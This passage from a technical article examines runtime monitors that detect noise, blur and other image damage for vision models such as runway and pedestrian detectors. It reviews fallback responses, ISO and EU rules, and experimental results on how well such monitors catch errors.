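A monitor can avoid most of this delay by using different rules for different responses. It can discard a frame at the first alarm, since a false alarm then does little harm, but stop the machine only after three alarms in five frames. It should also use a lower limit for ending an alarm than for starting one. If the alarm starts at a σ of 18.6 and ends at 16, a noise level that hovers around 18.6 won't switch the alarm on and off several times a second.

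### Rejecting, slowing down, handing over and switching

Rejecting a frame is the mildest response. The software ignores the model's answer and relies on the frames before and after. For example, an object tracker can assume that a pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed. This works for a brief disturbance, but after a second of rejected frames the pedestrian could be anywhere within a metre or two of the predicted position, and the system needs another response.

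Slowing down limits the damage that a wrong answer can do. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes a more general version, in which a supervising function without AI restricts the system's actions to a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the system behaves like the supervising function alone, and the AI model adds nothing.

Handing over to a person takes time, and the person may not react, so the system needs a fallback. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, recommends sending an alert when robustness is compromised and shutting the system down automatically if nobody responds within a set safe time. A lower warning threshold can give the person several extra minutes when conditions change gradually, as at dusk, but it can't help when low sun suddenly blinds the camera.

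Switching to another sensor helps if the second sensor doesn't fail for the same reason. If two cameras each fail in 1% of frames independently, both fail in 1 frame in 10,000. If darkness causes all the failures, both may fail together in nearly 1 frame in 100. The Bureau of Indian Standards therefore advises combining redundancy with diversity, for example in the sensors, the training data and the development teams. A lidar scanner supplies its own light, so at night it is a better back-up for a camera than a second camera is.

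Software can also switch between models. The two related transformers that Kim and colleagues tested would suit this, because one was more accurate on clean photographs and the other under heavy noise. The software could use the noise meter's reading to choose between them for each image, but it would have to keep both models in memory.

All these responses depend on the monitor raising the alarm. Practitioners told Heyn and colleagues that safety should come from both the model and the monitor, and objected that current practice often relies on the monitor alone. The factory example supports their view, since even a monitor that detected noise perfectly missed 18 of the 26 errors there. The practitioners also worried about computing power. Cars have little to spare, so a monitor that runs the model several times on each frame may not be feasible.

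### Correcting the input

Software can try to repair a bad input instead of rejecting it, for example by removing the noise or turning the image upright. This keeps the system running but can create new errors.

A scratch one pixel wide and 30 levels brighter than its surroundings is twice as strong as noise with a σ of 15. Averaging each 3 by 3 block reduces the noise to 5, but it also reduces the scratch to 10, because the scratch fills only three of the nine pixels. At each pixel, the scratch is still only twice as strong as the noise. A median filter does worse, because the middle value of the nine comes from the background, so the scratch disappears and the part looks flawless.

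A denoiser changes what the model receives, so the engineer has to measure the sensitivity curve again with the denoiser on. Suppose the factory's model then has an error rate of 3.0% up to a σ of 15, 4.2% at 25 and 5.5% at 30. The denoiser raises the error rate below 15 and lowers it above 15, so the software should use it only above 15. The error rate then reaches the 5% limit at a σ of about 28 instead of 22.5.

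Turning an image back works well when rotated images are common and the angle is easy to find. In the receipt tests by Goswami and colleagues, it restored nearly all of a text-recognition program's accuracy. When rotated images are rare, correction can cause more errors than it removes. If one image in 1,000 is rotated and the software makes errors about as often as Woehrer measured, it would spoil about 20 images for each one it repaired. In such cases, the software should correct only large angles that it has confirmed in some other way, for example with an accelerometer or over several frames.

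Small rotation corrections are often not worth making. Rotating the image adds blur and blank corners, and a model that tolerates 10 degrees of rotation gains nothing from a 3-degree correction. With an object detector, the software also has to rotate the predicted boxes back to match the original image. Otherwise, after a 10-degree correction, a box 500 pixels from the centre would be 87 pixels away from its object.

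### What standards and laws ask for

None of the main official texts gives a numerical limit for noise, translation or rotation. They mostly call for the developer to choose and justify the limits.

The most specific guidance is ISO's draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (December 2025). It requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. They must test each perturbation separately whenever possible, and also test meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and check it against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. If robustness depends on handing control to an operator, the assessment can cover how well the system detects when to do so.

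Under the draft, the developer must decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable, based on the task, the context and existing good practice. The draft covers only neural networks, so applying its method to decision trees would go beyond its scope. ISO lists the document as under development. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it offers methods but sets no requirements. It advises designers of a monitor to consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear in operation, how different monitors perform and what the system should do after detecting a fault. If the monitor itself uses AI, designers should also consider how independent it is of the model it monitors. BSI, the British standards body, lists the report as current.

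A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements. According to DIN, Germany's standards institute, the first part covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. A noise meter that switches off a robot would be an example of a conventional safety function. DIN lists the parts on requirements and guidance as projects. The part with examples was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS.

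For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. One of its objectives is that a system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), which for a landing camera could include limits on roll angle and image noise. Companies can use the paper to prepare for approval until formal rules are available, though it describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

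The EU's AI Act is binding law but much less specific. Its *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which back-up or fail-safe plans may help to achieve. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article gives no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. The paper proposes limiting how far a system's performance may deviate from its level under normal conditions, with a tighter limit where the risk is higher. A documented sensitivity curve would fit that approach well.

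An amendment of July 2026 postponed the application of Article 15, originally due on 2 August 2026, without changing its wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU legislation, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

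The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide whether a system in a product counts as high-risk. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The definition would therefore normally exclude a camera that looks for cosmetic scratches, but it would include one that stops a robot arm when a person comes near.

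## Do these monitors catch errors in practice?

Many experiments show that a monitor can recognise a damaged image. Fewer measure both how many of the model's errors the monitor catches and how many correct outputs it discards. Dario and colleagues counted both for a runway detector in April 2026, testing three kinds of monitor on the same images.

### Three monitors for one runway detector

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast model that draws boxes around objects. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. They counted an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box whose intersection over union with the true box was below 0.7. By this strict rule, it erred on 20.2% of the test images.

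The monitors worked as follows:

- The position monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude instead of the picture. It raised an alarm if the aircraft left the planned approach, for example by rolling or yawing more than 10 degrees.
- The image-statistics monitor calculated each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how evenly the pixels spread over the brightness levels). It raised an alarm if any one of these was extreme compared with the training images.
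- The internal-feature monitor read the values in the detector's last layer for each box. It had stored the ranges of these values for correct detections in training, and raised an alarm if a new detection fell outside them.

The table gives the results as percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate of accepted images |
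|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Position and internal features | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 9.7 of the 20.2 points of error, or about half. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 8.2 points. The detector was therefore only slightly more likely to be right on the accepted images than on all images.

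Errors made up 38% of the images that the internal-feature monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the position monitor and 21% for the image-statistics monitor. Random rejection would give 20.2%, and with about 2,200 images, chance alone could explain why the last two monitors did slightly better than that. Adding the image-statistics monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not lower the error rate of the accepted images.

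The position monitor did so little because the detector worked nearly as well outside the planned approach as inside it, even though the researchers had trained the detector only on images from inside. The problem with the image-statistics monitor was that it rejected 19% of the test images. Its limits would have rejected at most 8% of the training images if they had cut off 1% at each end of all four ranges. The test figure was presumably higher because the 79 new runways vary more than the 22 in training.

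Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, but that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. The first conclusion has much weaker support than the second, because adding a monitor would catch more errors even if the monitors rejected images at random, since together they would reject more images.

### The same detector in noise

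The researchers then damaged the 2,212 images in five ways, at three strengths each. They left the aircraft's position data unchanged, so the position monitor could not help. They therefore tested only the other two monitors.

The mildest Gaussian noise raised the detector's error rate to 31.9%. The image-statistics monitor caught all of these errors, but it rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of the 68% that the detector handled correctly. The monitor reacted in almost the same way to the strongest noise, where rejecting every image was reasonable because the detector was wrong on 81.6% of them.

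Other kinds of damage show how loosely its alarms followed the detector's errors:

| Damage | Detector's error rate | Images rejected by the image-statistics monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 94.7% |
| Gaussian noise, mildest | 31.9% | 99.8% |
| Frosted blur, middle level | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Defocus blur, middle level | 42.1% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6% | 100% |

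The frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor raised no more alarms than usual. The strongest fog harmed the detector less, yet the monitor rejected almost every foggy image. The monitor's limits come from the training images, so they would be the same however sensitive the detector was to noise.

A threshold based on this detector's sensitivity curve would depend on the error rate the aircraft can tolerate. The monitor should accept the mildest noise if the aircraft can tolerate a 35% error rate, but reject it if the limit is 25%. Dario and colleagues argue that such damage is rare enough for a high rejection rate to be acceptable. That seems reasonable for a fault lasting a few frames. But if a warm sensor produced mild noise for a whole approach, the aircraft would lose a detector that was still right about two-thirds of the time.

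None of the four statistics directly estimates noise. The amount of edges probably comes closest, but it is a poor substitute because of how it is defined. The monitor that inspired this one, described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), runs a Laplace filter over the grey image and counts the pixels where the response is at least 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. The simplest Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Noise of level σ then gives responses with a standard deviation of √20 × σ, or about 4.5σ.

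On a plain grey wall, the filter would falsely mark 0.5% of pixels as edges under noise with a σ of 2, 26% at a σ of 5 and 58% at a σ of 10, counting strong responses of either sign. The statistic therefore reacts strongly to noise, but it doesn't estimate σ, and an image of gravel can produce the same reading. A noise estimator with a threshold based on the detector's sensitivity curve might have separated the mild noise from the strong, but the experiment did not include one.

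The internal-feature monitor failed in the opposite direction. At the strongest noise level, it caught errors on 4.7% of the images, missed them on 76.9%, and rejected correct outputs on 8.5%. So it rejected nearly half of the detector's few correct outputs but only 6% of its wrong ones, which is far worse than rejecting images at random.

This is probably because the monitor checks only the boxes that the detector draws, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box. Dario and colleagues recommend checking the input first and using internal features only on images that pass. A monitor that reads internal features should also have a rule for images without detections, at least where an object is expected.

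### Flight tests with real pictures

Monitoring the operating conditions worked much better in flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for an air taxi. They used a small detector, YOLOv7-tiny, to find people on the landing site in images from the drone's downward-facing camera. For safety, they used mannequins instead of real people.

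The researchers based the operational design domain on the training data and their own judgement. It covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The drone also had to stay within a set area. An onboard monitor checked the flight sensors' readings against these limits. In October 2022 the team made 12 flights, some of them deliberately outside the limits, at an altitude of 10 or 80 metres, at 15 metres a second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

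The flights produced 6,993 pictures, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587. Across all the labelled pictures, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its boxes were correct. Within the limits, those figures were 87% and 96%.

This is a much larger improvement than the position monitor achieved for the runway detector, but the flights outside the limits were extreme. At 80 metres a person covers only a quarter as many pixels as at 40 metres, and a camera tilted by 45 degrees shows people from the side. By contrast, many of the runway images that the position monitor rejected may have been only slightly outside its limits. A limit on altitude or angle is useful when conditions beyond it make the model less accurate, and an engineer can find that out only by testing on both sides of the limit.

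The DLR results do not separate the effects of altitude, speed and angle, so it is unclear which limits mattered. They also do not show how much the limits reduce the system's availability. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, which is a lot for a system that decides whether a landing is safe. Several pictures of the same site might reveal some of the missed mannequins, but the tests did not measure this.

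On the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera vertical, so the altitude, speed and angle were all within their limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were almost the same as on normal flights, but the amount of edges was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on normal flights.

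The monitor's values clearly separated one blurred flight from several sharp ones over the same airfield, but these conditions were very different. A thinner smear on the lens, or a landing site covered in smooth snow, could give values in between. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so the tests did not show how an aircraft would respond to its alarms.

### Detecting damage or predicting an error?

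A monitor can recognise damaged pictures almost perfectly and still predict errors poorly. One example is a method that Becker and colleagues call a degradation manifold. They attached a small network to an object detector and trained this network on artificially damaged photographs. The training makes its outputs similar for different scenes with the same kind of damage, and different when the kinds of damage differ. The network therefore learns to describe a picture's damage and ignore its subject.

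The score compares a new picture's description *z* with μ, the average description of clean pictures, after scaling both to length 1:

score = 1 − *z* · μ.

A picture that resembles the clean ones scores close to 0. The calculation adds 0.67 milliseconds per image and leaves the detector unchanged.

The method's AUROC scores were high, reaching 97% for the strongest damage, but it can still miss many damaged pictures or flag many clean ones, depending on the threshold. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean pictures raise an alarm, the version for YOLOv10 missed 26% of the pictures with the mildest damage and 9% of those with the strongest. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of the pictures with the mildest damage would flag 57% of clean pictures.

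If one picture in 100 had mild damage, then out of 10,000 pictures, the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 74 of the 100 damaged ones and 495 of the clean ones. Only 13% of its alarms would concern damaged pictures, and the detector might be right about many of those damaged pictures.

For Gaussian noise alone, the separation was nearly perfect at every strength, with an AUROC of about 99.9%. But the average score tended to fall slightly as the noise grew across the five strengths tested. In this test, the monitor detected the noise but did not measure its strength, so an engineer whose model works at a σ of 10 but not 30 could not use this score to set the limit. The score rose steadily with noise on a different set of noisy pictures, closer to those in training, so its behaviour depends on how the tester makes the noise.

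Becker and colleagues state that the score is not a calibrated predictor of the detector's failures. They compared 24 kinds of damage at five strengths each and found that damage that was easier to detect generally reduced the detector's performance more. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, because detection of damage soon reaches nearly 100%, while the detector's losses still differ widely. These figures describe types of damage, so they are little help in judging whether the detector is wrong on a particular picture.

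The camera monitor by Aher (2026) has a similar limitation, although its purpose is to give a warning before a detector fails. A network estimates the severity *s*, from 0 to 1, of 12 kinds of damage to a driving picture. It combines them into a health score,

*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*w*₁₂,

where each exponent *w* expresses how dangerous that kind of damage is. Multiplying the terms lets one severe fault pull the whole score down. A score below 0.8 raises the alarm. With sensor noise alone, whose exponent is 1.05, this happens at a severity of about 0.19. With an obstruction on the lens, whose exponent is 1.84, it happens at about 0.11.

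The designer chose the exponents by judgement rather than deriving them from the sensitivity curve of the detector, a small YOLOv8 model. Aher increased the severity of each kind of damage in steps of 0.1 and recorded where the monitor raised its alarm and where the detector had lost a fifth of its accuracy. For seven kinds of damage the alarm came first, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. The margin was smallest for motion blur, at 0.1, and largest for JPEG compression, at 0.9.

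This margin, which the paper calls a lead time, is a difference in severity. How many seconds of warning it gives a driver depends on how fast the damage gets worse. A longer margin is not always better. For compression, the alarm came at a severity of 0.1 or less, but the detector did not lose a fifth of its accuracy until at least 0.9. If a camera stayed at 0.5, the monitor would raise constant alarms while the detector still worked tolerably well.

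The monitor raised an alarm for each of the other five kinds of damage, including sensor noise, although the detector never lost as much as a fifth of its accuracy. These were false alarms by the experiment's definition of failure, but they might be justified for a more sensitive detector.

### Doubts about monitors, and later answers

Well before these experiments, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, one each for a classifier's input, internal values and output. They used 79 datasets with five kinds of unusual data: new categories, noise, severe sensor faults, gradual changes in the data, and adversarial attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random.

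Ferreira and colleagues scored monitors separately on recognising ordinary data and on preventing classifier errors, two tasks that earlier tests had often mixed. A monitor that flagged an ordinary image failed the first task, but if the classifier was wrong about that image, the alarm still prevented an error.

In a 2023 conference paper, Guérin and colleagues based their argument for model scope on the same distinction. They also suggested building a monitor's record of normal internal values only from outputs the model got right. The internal-feature monitor for the runway detector used this method, and it was the most selective of the three on undamaged images.

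The earlier monitors trained on damaged images, including DOBI, predict performance under a given condition. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) instead trained a monitor on a detector's errors, to predict whether the detector had missed any person in a particular photograph.

The monitor compares the detector's internal values with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image encoder that may pick up information the detector overlooked. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes this angle small for photographs where the detector found everyone and large for those where it missed someone.

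The researchers tested it on 2,693 ordinary photographs, using a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows the percentage of people that the detector found in the photographs each monitor accepted. The last two columns are for drawings, paintings and other unusual pictures, and for pictures with rain, snow or fog.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Average over six unusual kinds of picture | Rain, snow and fog |
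|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | – | – |
| GRAM | 65.4 | 29.8 | 67.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 32.8 | 68.3 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 32.4 | 67.3 |
| Trained on missed people | 84.5 | 34.2 | 71.4 |

GRAM, nearest neighbours and ViM are standard methods for out-of-distribution detection. On ordinary photographs, they raised the share of people the detector found by about one percentage point, which supports the earlier criticism. A monitor trained on the detector's own misses raised it by 20 points. This share counts only people in photographs the monitor accepted, so it can rise without the detector finding more people.

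Most of the advantage disappeared on unusual pictures. The trained monitor beat nearest neighbours by only 1.4 points on average, and on sketches it did worse than both nearest neighbours and ViM. Like the model it monitors, a monitor trained on errors becomes less reliable outside its training distribution. The critics' problem is therefore largely solved for pictures like those in training, where labelled errors are available, but much less so for unfamiliar conditions.

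Training on errors is also no guarantee of success. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used real driving pictures and recorded where the detector YOLOv5x6 missed objects. Their monitor learned rules from each picture's weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The rules are "fuzzy" because a picture can match a rule to a degree. For conditions *o* and a rule's typical example *p*, the degree is

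1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖²/*s*²),

where *s* measures how widely the rule's examples vary. An exact match gives 1, and a picture at distance *s* from the example gives 0.5.

The result was ten human-readable rules. Two of them described conditions in which the detector was unreliable, such as a dark picture of a city street on a clear night. The researchers excluded both conditions from the operating domain and tested the monitor on the remaining pictures.

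| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

These figures show that the fuzzy monitor increased safety less than its competitors, contrary to the paper's abstract. It rarely raised an alarm, so it rejected few correct outputs but caught only about one error in 25. In a stricter test, which counted only missed cars directly ahead, it caught none, but there were probably only about a dozen such cases, so that result alone would prove little.

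The detector still missed something in about 41% of the pictures after Salvi and colleagues excluded the bad conditions, so their suggestion that little safety remained to be gained is hard to accept. A better explanation is that the inputs contain too little information. Weather and average brightness can be the same for a picture with a clearly visible car and one with a car half-hidden behind a van. The decision tree used the same inputs, and 48% of the pictures it rejected were errors, not much better than 41%.

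The comparison is also flawed because errors caught and errors missed should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums range from 39.6% to 47.5% across the paper's monitors. Small differences between monitors therefore mean little, although the fuzzy monitor's catch rate is too far below the others to be explained this way. The readable rules may still be useful for describing where a detector works well, which was the project's other aim.

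### How much of the evidence is artificial?

Most evidence on noise and other image damage comes from clean pictures that researchers altered with software. They know exactly what they added and can compare the same scene with and without the damage, but the alterations are usually simpler than real faults.

| Experiment | Pictures | Damage or unusual conditions | Did it count the model's errors? |
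|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector | Synthetic | Added by software | Yes, for each image |
| DLR flights | Real, with mannequins | Real flight conditions, tape on the lens | Yes for flight conditions, no for the tape |
| Degradation manifold | Real | Mostly added by software, some real weather | Only as averages for each kind of damage |
| Camera health score | Real | Added by software, with a separate test on real weather | Only as averages, and not for real weather |
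| Monitor trained on missed people | Real | Weather, drawings and other unusual pictures | Yes |
| Fuzzy rules | Real | Ordinary driving conditions | Yes, for each image |

The two monitors tested on both artificial damage and real weather give some idea of how performance differs between them. For real heavy rain, snow and fog, the degradation manifold's AUROC ranged from 64% to 91%, well below its results on strong artificial damage. Adding artificial weather to the training raised this to between 72% and 97%. On light snow, the monitor did little better than guessing (51%) without the extra training and reached 81% with it. Becker and colleagues also left ambiguous cases out of the heavy-weather tests, so an ordinary rainy drive would probably give lower figures.

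Aher's monitor recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, without training on real bad weather. The test did not record whether the object detector failed on the same pictures, so it does not show whether the monitor catches the detector's errors. The early-warning result comes entirely from artificially damaged pictures.

None of these experiments varied real sensor noise. The tests with artificial noise added it to finished pictures, but in a real camera noise arises before denoising and compression, which can hide much of it from a monitor. If a camera saves processed pictures, a monitor will therefore probably detect noise less reliably than the near-perfect results for Gaussian noise suggest. The evidence on physical rotation is slightly better, because the DLR flights used a tilted camera, but only at the extreme angle of 45 degrees. None of the experiments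 tested whether a monitor could catch errors caused by shifts of a few pixels.

Aher describes a test that would fill part of this gap. Researchers would continuously record visibility, dirt on the lens, lighting and the detector's performance together on real drives.
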